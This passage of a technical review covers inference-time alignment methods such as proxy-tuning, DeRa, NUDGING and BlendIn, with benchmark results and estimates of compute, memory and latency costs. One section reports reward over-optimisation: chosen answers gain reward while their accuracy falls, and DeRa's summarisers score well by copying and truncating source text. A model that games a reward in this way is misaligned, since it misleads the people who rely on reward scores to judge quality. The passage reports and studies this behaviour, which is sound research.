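AAD had the highest score for all four models on all six datasets. Choosing the best of several answers from the aligned model matched AAD in one case, on Skywork, with four answers and about twice the computation. On Argilla, even the best of fifty answers scored lower than AAD.

These scores come from reward models, so they show that AAD follows a reward well, not necessarily that it writes better answers. Best-of-two also depends on its picker, and the HH-RLHF picker agreed with held-out human preferences only 62% of the time. AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation that doesn't use the oracles, gave more mixed results. AAD won at least 73% of comparisons with best-of-two when the models had trained on Skywork data. With Nectar data, AAD won only 48% and 50% on the two Qwen models.

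Berdoz and colleagues also used AAD to write preferred answers for a new round of DPO. After that round, a model trained on only a tenth of the original preference data performed nearly as well as one trained on all of it, and it needed no second model at run time.

### Methods that train a value function

Other methods do train a model to guide generation. A value function estimates the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. The log ratio of an aligned and a reference model can serve as an implicit value function, because both models assign probabilities to partial answers. An explicit value function is a separate model trained to make this estimate. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains one to predict the final reward from every partial answer by minimising the squared error. This requires a reward model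 to supply the final scores.

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed in 2023, guides a frozen language model with an explicit value function of this kind. The method can use the value to adjust the probability of each next token or to choose between longer passages.

Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) uses both an implicit and an explicit value function. The implicit one adjusts each token, as in proxy-tuning. The explicit one ranks the unfinished drafts every 30 tokens. IVG keeps the best two and continues each in two ways, which produces four drafts for the next ranking.

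The table shows each part's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, in percent and corrected for answer length, for two Llama 2 chat models. The implicit value came from a public pair of 7B models, Tülu 2 before and after DPO.

| Guidance | 7B chat | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| Implicit value on tokens | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| Implicit value on drafts | 12.0 | 18.6 |
| Explicit value on drafts | 13.8 | 19.3 |
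| Implicit on tokens, explicit on drafts (IVG) | 16.5 | 20.7 |

Blending token by token barely helped on its own here and made the larger model slightly worse. One likely reason is that Meta had already aligned both models, which left less for a small public pair to add. On drafts, the explicit value did better, but the implicit value still gained about two points without new training.

The best choice also depended on the task. When the researchers steered models from the GPT-2 family towards positive film reviews, the implicit value worked well on single tokens, because replacing "dislike" with "like" is often enough. For summaries, the explicit value helped more when applied to longer stretches of text. The researchers had no theory to explain this difference. A developer with a good public pair of models can skip training a value function, but these results suggest that doing so would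 reduce quality somewhat.

### Can a blend over-optimise its reward?

Over-optimising a trained reward model leads to reward hacking at inference time as well as in training. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote between 2 and 48 answers to each question in a knowledge test, and a reward model chose one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers' reward kept rising even after their accuracy began to fall. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in Qwen3-8B when a reward model guided each token. Stronger guidance raised the reward, but GPT-4 judged the answers less favourably.

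The derivation gives good reason to expect this in blends, since raising the weight λ lowers the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a flawed reward does more damage as its errors grow and the penalty falls. Implicit rewards can also be flawed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies of DPO which found that its implicit reward departs from human intent when the model moves far from its reference. The model then concentrates on a narrow set of safe but unhelpful responses.

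DeRa's experiments provide direct evidence. In the test with the length reward, the model could score perfectly by copying the source text and cutting it off after 40 to 50 tokens. As the weight rose, the reward increased, but PaLM 2 rated the summaries lower. The retrained models declined as well, so the problem came from the reward and not just the token-by-token approximation. In another test, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any. It did so faithfully at a weight of 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray fragments of text. This test had no retrained model for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the incoherence came from the reward and how much from the approximation.

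AAD showed a similar weakness when Berdoz and colleagues combined it with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and continues the best ones. On Skywork data, the oracle's scores dropped rapidly as the number of partial answers grew, even though a wider search should find answers with a higher implicit reward. The researchers fixed this by applying the log ratio only where the aligned model was uncertain about the next token, which stopped the ratio from overriding obvious continuations.

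How serious over-optimisation looks depends partly on the measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that earlier criticism of choosing the best of several answers relied on the expected true reward. If the measure is instead how often the chosen answer beats another, the method is optimal under mild conditions, provided the number of answers is tuned properly. It is just as important to tune the weight of a blend.

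Limits on the reward help too. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* found that a tight enough cap prevented the decline even under stronger guidance, and AAD's filter on unlikely tokens has a similar effect. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) instead fit the weights to examples with known answers. They paired a vision-language model, which answered 63% of a set of science questions correctly, with an artificial reward whose error rate they controlled. Following the reward alone was only as accurate as the reward. With weights fitted on 200 questions, the combination did better than either part when the reward was good and roughly matched the model's own accuracy when the reward was unreliable. When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, which is close to guessing on this test, a negative weight made it useful as evidence of which answers were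 wrong.

### When the models have no common reference

The log ratio measures preferences only if preference training is the main difference between the two models. It can be computed for any two models, but if they come from different developers or differ in size, it also reflects differences in knowledge. Suppose a large base model gives the correct year of an event a probability of 0.9 and an unrelated small guidance model gives it 0.3. The implicit reward then penalizes the correct year. A logit average with a weight of 2 would cut that year's score from 0.9 to 0.1 before rescaling. *ALIGNBEAM* runs this risk with its specialist models.

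Proxy-tuning and IVG apply the log ratio of two small models to a larger one, so the reference doesn't have to be the base model. For whole answers, the result is the optimum for the small pair's implicit reward, with the penalty now measured from the large model instead of the small reference. This works to the extent that the reward also suits the large model's answers.

The derivation doesn't cover every kind of blend. BlendIn averages probabilities, which isn't equivalent to scaling a log ratio, so its weight can't be interpreted as a penalty. NUDGING doesn't compare the two distributions. Either method may work well, but the argument from implicit rewards is no reason to expect it.

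Wang and colleagues combine unrelated models by multiplying their scores for whole answers. They first raise each model's score to a power, which serves as that model's weight, and they fit the weights to examples. In their test on arithmetic word problems, one of four small models wrote up to 200 candidate answers and all four scored them. Gemma-3-1B alone solved 43.7% of the problems. Choosing among its candidates with equal weights raised this to 55.5%, and fitted weights raised it to 62.8%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, both equal and fitted weights raised the share solved from 81.5% to 84.3%.

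Fitting the weights required 200 problems with known solutions, which replaced the shared reference model as the source of information about what counts as a good answer. Some weights were negative. For example, when Qwen2-1.5B generated the candidates, a higher probability from Gemma lowered an answer's score.

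## What does running two or three models cost per token?

How much the extra models in a blend matter depends on whether the operator is most limited by latency (how long a user waits for an answer), throughput (how many tokens a server produces per second for all its users together), computation or memory. A method can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, two models running at the same time on separate processors barely lengthen the wait, but they occupy twice the hardware.

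### Fetching weights takes longer than using them

A forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, plus a smaller number that grows with the length of the text. An 8B model needs about 16 billion operations, and a 1B guidance model adds 2 billion, or 12.5%. Combining the outputs adds almost no compute, since the logit offset takes roughly 100,000 operations with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2's.

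Here N counts only the weights that the model uses for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use a different small part of their weights for each token. If a base model has 100 billion weights but uses only 10 billion for each token, a guidance model that uses all of its 5 billion weights adds 50% to the computation, not the 5% you would get by comparing total sizes.

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass because they are already there, so the processor uses each weight it fetches from memory hundreds of times. But the model writes the answer one token at a time, so the processor has to fetch every weight again for each token.

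At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the 8B model occupies 16 GB. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU), can fetch about 2,000 GB per second and perform about 300 trillion operations per second. For a single user, fetching the weights takes 8 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. A 1B guidance model adds 2 GB of weights, which take another 1 millisecond to fetch. Running the two models in turn should take about 12.5% longer than running the 8B model alone, before any overheads.

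That percentage changes if the models use different precisions. Compressing the 8B model to 4 bits per weight shrinks it to 4 GB, so an uncompressed 1B guidance model adds 50% to the data the processor has to fetch.

Servers waste less time by batching, which means fetching the weights once to produce one token for each of many users. By the figures above, an A100 could serve about 150 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as fetching the weights, but in practice it often runs out of memory first.

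### The KV cache and the full server

For every token it has processed, a model keeps intermediate results called keys and values, which it consults when it writes later tokens. This store is the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Its size per token of text is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 heads of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that makes about 0.13 MB per token, or 1.05 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

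Each model in a blend needs its own cache for each user, because the stored numbers depend on the model's weights. Llama 3.2 1B has half as many layers as the 8B model and half as many numbers per head, so adding it to the 8B model increases the size of the cache by 25%, but the size of the weights by only about 12.5%.

Adding small models can increase the key-value cache by a much larger proportion than the weights. Llama 2 70B shares keys and values among groups of attention heads, so its cache needs only 0.33 MB per token. The 7B model of the same family doesn't share them and needs 0.52 MB. When proxy-tuning adds two 7B models to the 70B model, the weights grow by a fifth, while the cache for each user more than quadruples.

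The table shows the consequences for a processor with 80 GB of memory and the A100's speed, when every user has an 8,000-token conversation. The figures assume that the models run in turn. They are better than a real server would achieve, because they also assume that memory works at full speed and holds only weights and caches.

| Models | Weights, GB | Cache per user, GB | Users that fit | One user alone, ms per token | Full server, tokens per second |
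|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 | 1.05 | 61 | 8.5 | 1,530 |
| 8B and one 1B | 18 | 1.31 | 47 | 9.7 | 1,180 |
| 8B and two 1B (logit offset) | 20 | 1.57 | 38 | 10.8 | 950 |
| Two 8B | 32 | 2.10 | 22 | 17.0 | 560 |

Adding one 1B model makes a lone user wait about 13% longer and cuts the throughput of a full server by 23%. On the full server, each round of tokens takes about 40 milliseconds with or without the second model, because the processor fetches nearly 80 GB either way. Users who already have a place on the server wouldn't notice a slowdown, but each round produces 47 tokens instead of 61. If conversations are so short that arithmetic becomes the limit, throughput falls by only about 11%.

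DeRa's two models are the same size, and Liu, Guo and colleagues say that using both doubles decoding time and memory. The last row matches this for a single user. On a full server, though, throughput falls by 63%, because the second set of weights also leaves less memory for the caches.

### Timing proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues timed proxy-tuning with Llama 2 models against Meta's chat model of the same size, which takes as much compute to run as the base model. Their prompts repeated the word "hi", and they forced each answer to an exact length. They generated 100 answers in each setting, using one A100 for the 13B model and five for the 70B model, with nothing else running. The table gives the average seconds per answer.

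| Tokens in prompt and answer | 13B chat | 13B proxy-tuned | Slowdown | 70B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 | 41.55 | 2.54 | 55.73 | 88.17 | 1.58 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 2.32 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.63 |

Based on parameter counts, the smaller blend should be slower by a factor of (13 + 7 + 7) ÷ 13, or 2.1, and the larger one by a factor of (70 + 7 + 7) ÷ 70, or 1.2. The measured averages are about 2.4 and 1.5. Liu, Han and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to running the three models one after another. But the parameter-based estimate already assumes this, so the gap between the estimated and measured slowdowns must have another cause.

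The timings suggest that the time per token depends more on the number of layers than on the number of parameters. In the long answers, the 13B chat model took 32 milliseconds per token, although an A100 can fetch its 26 GB of weights in 13 milliseconds. Each layer runs as a series of small programs that the computer launches one by one, and launching them takes about as long for a small layer as for a large one. The 13B model has 40 layers, so it took 0.80 milliseconds per layer. The two 7B models have 64 layers between them and added 49 milliseconds, or 0.77 per layer, even though their layers are a third smaller. If time depended only on the number of layers, the 13B blend would take 2.6 times as long per token as the 13B model alone, which is close to the 2.54 times measured on long answers.

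For the 70B blend, counting layers gives a prediction of 1.8, which is too high because that model's layers are much larger and fetching their weights takes a bigger share of the time. Its five processors also had to pass data to one another. Small models running in basic research software are therefore slower than their size suggests. Modern serving programs record the sequence of launches and replay it, which should bring their speed closer to what parameter counts predict.

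In the same measurements, lengthening the prompt from 8 to 512 tokens added only about 0.07 seconds for the 13B chat model, roughly the time it needs to generate two tokens. For both model sizes, the slowdown was smallest with the long prompt. Processing a prompt keeps the processor busy with arithmetic, so the fixed time needed to launch each layer matters less.

Running the models in parallel removes most of the added delay. In a pilot, Liu, Han and colleagues put the three models on three GPUs, which exchanged logits after every token. The blend took about as long as the tuned model alone, because the wait depends only on the slowest model plus the exchange. However, it occupied three processors for that time. If a long answer took exactly as long as it did with the 13B chat model, the blend would use 49 seconds of processor time, compared with 42 when one processor runs the models in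 turn and 16 for the chat model alone. The user would wait less than half as long as when the models run in turn, but the operator would pay slightly more, because the small models' GPUs sit idle while the large model finishes.

### Why the published slowdowns disagree

Other papers give much larger figures for proxy-tuning. Fei and colleagues report that it took 5,330 seconds on 100 GSM8K problems, 18.6 times as long as the 286 seconds NUDGING took. NUDGING also uses two models, so this ratio isn't a slowdown relative to the base model.

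Proxy-tuning took longer than NUDGING partly because of how the researchers ran the test. They sent requests to the models through an interface and didn't keep the KV cache between requests. In this setup, proxy-tuning needs a request to each of three models for every token, or 600 requests for a 200-token answer. NUDGING lets a model write several tokens per request, so it needs about 20 requests to each of two models, or 40 in all. Proxy-tuning therefore makes about 15 times as many requests. Averaging the outputs of two models takes about 10 times as many requests as NUDGING, and it took 10.6 times as long in the same test. The number of requests accounts for most of the difference in both cases. Proxy-tuning also had to retrieve the 100 most likely tokens from each model, which may explain some of the rest.

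Without a cache, each request also makes the model process the prompt and the unfinished answer again. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 200, each model processes 39,900 tokens instead of about 300. Models process existing text quickly, so this adds less delay than the token count might suggest, but it still adds a great deal of computation. Multiplying 18.6 by NUDGING's own overhead of about 15% wouldn't give the slowdown relative to the base model, because Fei and colleagues measured that overhead with a different program that used a cache.

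Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who developed ALIGNBEAM, found that proxy-tuning slowed Qwen3-8B-Base by a factor of 4.9 to 5.4. But their test program was built to produce three candidate answers per question, and they used it for proxy-tuning too so that the methods would be comparable. Their guidance model had 3 billion parameters. If its untuned version was the same size, parameter counts predict a slowdown of (8 + 3 + 3) ÷ 8, or 1.75, for one answer. Writing three answers one after another would raise this to 5.25, which is within the measured range. The match could be partly luck, since fixed overhead per layer should increase the slowdown and processing the candidates as a batch would reduce it. Still, the slowdown for a single answer should be much smaller than the one measured.

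The slowdown depends on the sizes of the models, whether they run one after another, what the program caches and how many answers it writes, so a figure from one system doesn't carry over to another. All three papers measured how long answers took, not how many tokens a busy server could produce. Throughput matters more for a company with many users, and the calculation above suggests that it can suffer considerably more than response time.

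### Averaging the weights

When two models have the same architecture and one began as a copy of the other, a developer can average their weights instead of their logits:

new weights = (1 − λ) · reference weights + λ · aligned weights

The result is a single model that runs at normal speed and needs one cache. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried this as a version of DeRa that needs less computation. They found it works but performs worse than blending logits, in line with earlier research on combining weights.

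Averaging two models' outputs differs from averaging their weights because a model applies its weights one after another. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights in turn. If one version has the weights 3 and 1 and another has 1 and 3, both triple the input, so the average of their outputs is also triple the input. Averaging the weights gives 2 and 2, which quadruples the input.

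Averaging weights also means that users can't each have their own λ. An operator who wants several strengths has to keep several merged models.

### Two paths through one model

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhu, Xie and colleagues keep both sets of logits but use only one large set of weights. They copy the model's bottom layer and insert the copy, called a layer adapter, in front of the original layers. They then train only the adapter, which initially passes its input through unchanged.

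During generation, each token takes two paths. One goes through only the original layers and gives the reference model's logits. The other goes through the adapter first and gives the aligned model's logits. The program then combines the two sets of logits with a weight λ, as in DeRa. The paths have to stay separate until then. Merging them in the early layers often made the model produce endless exclamation marks.

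The method requires a little training. For Qwen2.5-7B, it updated 222 million parameters in 50 minutes, while full fine-tuning took 3 hours and 35 minutes.

Even with shared weights, the two paths need about twice the computation of one, and two KV caches. If the program handles both paths as a batch of two, the processor fetches the shared weights only once, so the 8B model in the earlier example would need about 9.3 milliseconds per token for a lone user, compared with 17.0 for two separate models. On a full server, the doubled cache leaves room for 29 users and about 740 tokens per second, compared with 560 for two separate models. This is still only about half the throughput of the base model alone. Zhu and colleagues saw throughput fall when they built the method into vLLM, a widely used serving program that batches requests. They suggest compressing the two caches, which should have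 much in common.

The adapter also produces lower-quality responses than two full models. On Arena-Hard, an automatic test of difficult user requests, Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter and a λ of 2 won 50.3% of comparisons, against 58.0% for DeRa with two full models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 34.3% and 36.3%. The adapter still did better than the fully fine-tuned model without blending, which won 45.5% on Qwen and 26.2% on Llama.

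The adapter did poorly in conversations with more than one question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score for the second answer in MT-Bench fell to 5.58 with the adapter at λ = 2, compared with 8.28 for DeRa and 7.80 for the fully fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only single questions. But the other two methods used the same data and didn't have this problem, so the adapter itself is probably part of the cause.

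### Shorter answers and a single final model

The computation an answer takes also depends on its length, which blending can change. Zhu and colleagues trained an adapter on short solutions and added it to a 1.5B reasoning model from DeepSeek. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 0.25 shortened the average answer from 4,699 tokens to 3,321, while accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.7%. Running two paths per token would still raise the computation per answer by about 40%. A single user might get the answer sooner, though, because running both paths as a batch adds little time per token. On the harder 2024 AIME, the same setting shortened answers by only 5% and lowered accuracy from 30% to 25%.

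The same researchers also kept the effect of a blend without running two models to generate answers. They trained the reference model to imitate the blended distribution of the reference model and an aligned model, using 200 steps of 16 examples each. With a λ of 1.5, the resulting model solved 41% of the AIME problems, against 30% for the reference model and 37.5% for the aligned one. The lead over the aligned model is about one problem in 30. But the new model's answers were 36% shorter than the reference model's, and each token takes only the compute of one model. The method still requires an aligned model, which took 3,800 A100 hours to train.

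### Smaller guidance models

The simplest way to reduce the overhead is to use a smaller guidance model. The overhead shrinks less than the parameter count, because a small model still has many layers to launch and a cache to store. ThinkLogit's two small models add only 9% to the parameters of its 32B base model, but they make each token take 33% longer.

A very small guidance model may also give worse guidance. Fei and colleagues found that NUDGING gained little from a larger one, but size made a clear difference to refusals in an experiment by Chawla and colleagues. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, a guidance model of 0.5 billion parameters made it refuse 71% of the harmful requests in one test, while a 7B guidance model raised this to 95%. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive caution, the refusal rate was 79% with the smaller guidance model and 40% with the larger one.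 Chawla and colleagues think the quality of a model's safety training matters more than its size, but the two are hard to separate in this comparison.

Even a well-chosen guidance model usually leaves the base model's most likely next token unchanged. Liu, Han and colleagues found that proxy-tuning changed the 13B model's top choice for 13.5% of tokens on arithmetic problems, 17.3% on open-ended instructions and 24.6% on prompts with hateful text. The changes were most common near the start of an answer. Under greedy decoding, skipping the two small models for at least three quarters of the tokens would not have affected the choice. Guiding only the first few tokens didn't work well, though, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition once the guidance stopped.

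## Can the second model be consulted only when the first is uncertain?

A program needs a way to tell where guidance matters, using little compute, so that it can skip the guidance model where it would make no difference. NUDGING and BlendIn use the base model's uncertainty and consult the guidance model only where the base model's highest probability falls below a threshold. Checking this takes no extra compute because the base model calculates its probabilities anyway.

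### Where base and aligned models disagree

Fei and colleagues, who presented NUDGING at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), first checked whether uncertainty is a good signal for when to consult the second model. For each of three large base models, they had the aligned version answer 200 questions each on arithmetic, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. They then checked every position in those answers and called it alignment-related if the base model ranked the aligned model's preferred token below third.

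The base model's top probability fell below a threshold of 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related positions. Alignment-related positions therefore make up less than 14% of an answer. The two models disagreed more often when the base model was less certain. When Llama 2 70B had a top probability below 0.1 on arithmetic problems, it disagreed with its chat version over 90% of the time.

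The guidance model also has to predict roughly what a large aligned model would produce. At alignment-related positions, the large aligned model's top token was among the small guidance model's top three 58% to 88% of the time for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, depending on the task, but only 38% to 47% of the time for OLMo.

These measurements all come from text that an aligned model wrote. In a blend, the base model writes most of the text, and after a mistake it may continue with full confidence. The 80% figure is therefore probably optimistic for actual use.

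### How NUDGING writes an answer

NUDGING repeats the following steps:

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution. If its top probability reaches the threshold, the program adds a token from the base model and repeats this step.
2. If not, the guidance model reads the text so far and writes up to 16 tokens, which is called the lookahead.
3. If the guidance model ends its answer within those 16 tokens, the program adds them all and stops.
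4. Otherwise the program keeps only the first word, throws the rest away and returns to the base model.

The program keeps a whole word because single tokens from the two models could combine into the wrong word. Llama 2's chat model often began an arithmetic answer with "Sure", which the base model completed to "Surely", and the answers that followed were usually worse.

The program uses the lookahead to determine when to stop. A base model tends to continue after it has answered, often by generating another question. The guidance model has learned to stop, so the program uses its output to determine whether the answer is finished. As a safeguard, the program also stops after 512 tokens or when the guidance model outputs the same word three times in a row.

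Fei and colleagues found that most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "1." or "Here", while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. In one problem, Doxa eats a slice of apple, her sister eats one more than her, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama 2 70B alone answered 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With guidance, the answer began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and gave the correct total of 6.

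### How well NUDGING does

The table gives average scores in percent over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. The models got an instruction but no worked examples. Fei and colleagues used the thresholds that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other models, though anything from 0.2 to 0.5 worked fairly well.

| Base model and guidance model | Base alone | Guidance alone | NUDGING | Aligned version of the base model |
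|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

NUDGING beat the fully aligned model for Llama 2 and OLMo, but each lead depends on a single benchmark. For Llama 2, that benchmark is a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. The aligned chat model tended to reply that the chance was 50%, and scored 38.3% against NUDGING's 57.4%. Averaged over the other ten benchmarks, the chat model leads by 58.6% to 57.9%. For OLMo, the benchmark is a set of arithmetic problems on which NUDGING scored 71.1% and the aligned model 32.8%. Without that set, the aligned model leads by 39.8% to 37.8%. It is fair to call NUDGING about as good as the aligned model for these two families, but not better.

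The base models' low scores when run alone are a poor measure of what they know. For mathematics, Fei and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer, so a base model that answered correctly and then went on to write a new question usually got no credit. Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems alone and 74.6% with guidance, but its 2B guidance model solved 63.8% alone. The large model therefore added about 11 points to the small model's score, and full alignment training would have added another 11.

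Fei and colleagues also compared NUDGING with the URIAL prompt, which contained three sample answers. On the 11 benchmarks, the prompt scored at least ten points lower than NUDGING for every model family. On open-ended instructions, where GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, the prompt did slightly better for Llama 2 (4.39 against 4.24) and about as well for the other two families. A guidance model may therefore not be worth running for everyday requests. But the same prompt doesn't suit every model. It caused OLMo to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and OLMo's benchmark average fell from 28.9% without the prompt to 16.2% with it.

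NUDGING also scored higher than proxy-tuning and plain averaging, by 5 to 10 points on average in most cases. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers limited averaging to the five most likely tokens from each model and proxy-tuning to only the top hundred.

Since NUDGING passes words between models, it can pair models from different families. With Llama 2's 7B chat model as the guide, Gemma 2 27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 48.5% for Llama 2's 70B chat model and 85.4% for Gemma's own aligned version. Such a pairing is most useful just after a new base model comes out, before anyone has aligned it.

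Results were worse with Llama 3, which is closer to current models. The table compares percentage scores when Llama 3's 8B instruction-tuned model guided the 70B base model.

| Test | 70B base | 8B aligned | NUDGING | 70B aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |

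On arithmetic, the 8B model alone gave better answers than the 8B and 70B models combined. Fei and colleagues explain that Meta had trained the aligned Llama 3 models specifically in mathematics, coding and reasoning, so the small aligned model was better than the large base model at arithmetic itself, not just at presenting answers. Developers have since put more effort into this kind of training, so the Llama 3 result is a better guide to current models than the Llama 2 result.

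Guidance can also worsen the response to an instruction that the base model partly follows on its own. When a user asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Llama 2 70B without guidance produced words such as "young, yummy, yogic". With guidance, it introduced such a sentence but then wrote "You are a helpful assistant."

### What skipping the guidance model saves

Even at an intervention rate of 10%, the guidance model has to process nearly every token of the answer, as it would in a continuous blend. Its prediction depends on the whole text, so before it can suggest a word it must process everything the base model has written since the last intervention.

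Selective guidance reduces waiting time but leaves computation almost unchanged, because the guidance model still processes every token. In a continuous blend, the processor fetches the guidance model's weights once for every token. With selective guidance, the guidance model processes about ten accumulated tokens in a single forward pass, as it does with a prompt, and that takes hardly longer than a pass over one token.

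The table applies this to the 8B base model and 1B guidance model from the per-token estimates above, for a 200-token answer with 20 interventions. Its figures are for models that run in turn and both keep their KV caches, and they exclude the prompt and any fixed overheads.

| When the guidance model runs | Its forward passes | Tokens it processes | Added waiting time | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
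| At every token | 200 | 200 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| At 20 tokens, writing one token each time | 20 | 200 | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| At 20 tokens, with a 16-token lookahead | 320 | about 500 | 20% | about 31% |

Without the lookahead, selective guidance removes nine tenths of the added waiting time but does not reduce the added computation. The lookahead more than cancels that gain because the guidance model generates 16 tokens, one at a time, to contribute a single word. At an intervention rate of 10%, it generates 1.6 tokens for every token in the answer.

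This fits the throughput that Fei and colleagues measured. With Llama 2 7B chat guiding the 70B base model and both caches in use, NUDGING ran at 0.87 times the throughput of the base model alone, so an answer took about 15% longer. By parameter count, a pass through the 7B model takes a tenth of the compute of a pass through the 70B model, so 1.6 guidance tokens per answer token should add 16%. Running the 7B model at every token should add only 10%. The match between the estimated 16% and the measured 15% may be partly luck, because the estimate ignores fixed overheads and assumes an intervention rate of 10%. Still, the low overhead seems to come from the guidance model's small size rather than from how rarely it intervenes.

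A shorter lookahead would be faster. A single-token lookahead would add about 1% by the same estimate, but it would give the guidance model less control over where the answer ends. Fei and colleagues chose 16 tokens as a compromise.

There is a separate cost when the models run behind a programming interface. In that version of NUDGING, the base model writes 16 tokens per request, and the program discards everything from the first uncertain token onwards. Fei and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of base-model tokens that the program throws away:

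discarded share ≤ L ÷ (1 ÷ R + L − 1)

Here L is the number of tokens per request and R is the intervention rate. On open-ended instructions, Llama 2 had an intervention rate of 15.7%, so the limit is 16 ÷ (6.4 + 15), or 75%. The measured share was 73% for Llama 2, 76% for OLMo and 48% for Gemma 2, which needed guidance for only 5.5% of its tokens. At 75%, the base model writes four tokens for each one the program keeps. The version with caches avoids this waste by checking the base model's probability at every token.

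Selective guidance doesn't reduce memory use either. The guidance model has to stay loaded, and its cache has to cover all the text it has read. In the earlier example of an 80 GB processor, adding the 1B model would still reduce the number of users from 61 to 47. Such a server would also lose most of the saving in weight fetches. If each of 47 users has a 10% chance of needing guidance at a given token, the chance that at least one needs it is over 99%, so the processor has to fetch the guidance model's weights in almost every round.

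A later measurement was much less favourable than 15%. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) timed 50 programming requests, one after another, with models served through vLLM.

| Method | Seconds per request | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| BlendIn | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| NUDGING | 31.5 | 7.0 |

NUDGING consulted the guidance model about 31 times per request. With a lookahead of 16, that could amount to nearly 500 guidance tokens, plus the base-model tokens that the program discarded. The guidance model was also probably about as large as the 7B base model, whereas in the earlier test it was a tenth of the size. BlendIn has no lookahead, but its program called the base model separately for every token, about 270 times per request. Both slowdowns therefore reflect how the programs sent their requests as well as the methods. Gan and colleagues were also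 presenting a rival method, CREST, which adjusts the base model's internal activations and had a slowdown of 1.3. Even so, anyone who builds NUDGING on an ordinary interface will probably see a slowdown closer to their figure than to 15%.

### What a high intervention rate means

BlendIn (Gan et al., *Findings of ACL*, July 2026) tested NUDGING on pairs drawn from nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Across six benchmarks, some pairs did much better than the base model alone and others did worse. Pairs in which the guidance model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do poorly. The negative correlation between the guidance model's share of tokens and performance was statistically significant on three benchmarks, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest.

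Gan and colleagues attribute the pattern to compounding errors. If the guidance model inserts a wrong token, such as a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, the base model has to continue from text that makes less sense. It becomes uncertain again, which brings in more bad guidance. Good guidance seems to make the base model more certain. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that when Llama 3's 8B instruction-tuned model guided the 70B base model, most interventions came early in the answer, and a few stylistic tokens were enough to make the base model's later predictions more concentrated.

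A correlation across pairs doesn't prove this, because a weak base model could be both uncertain and inaccurate whichever model guides it. But pairs with the same base model provide some evidence. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B with a Qwen guide had an intervention rate of about 22%, and NUDGING scored 0.27. With a Gemma guide, the rate was about 15% and the score was 0.59. The choice of guide evidently affects how often the guide intervenes.

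Limiting the number of interventions didn't solve the problem. When Gan and colleagues switched off all guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%, GSM8K scores fell for all four model pairs they tested, from 0.67 to 0.58 for the best pair. A high rate seems to be a symptom of bad guidance, and a cap removes good suggestions along with bad ones.

### How BlendIn sets the weight

BlendIn keeps NUDGING's rule for when to intervene, with a default threshold of 0.4, but then averages the two models' probabilities. The weight of the guidance model in that average changes from token to token:

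α = top guidance probability ÷ (top base probability + top guidance probability) + 0.1 · b(t)

Here t is the guidance model's most probable token, and b(t) is the probability that the base model gives it. The program caps the result at one. The fraction gives more weight to whichever model is more confident. The last term adds at most 0.1 when t is also plausible under the base model.

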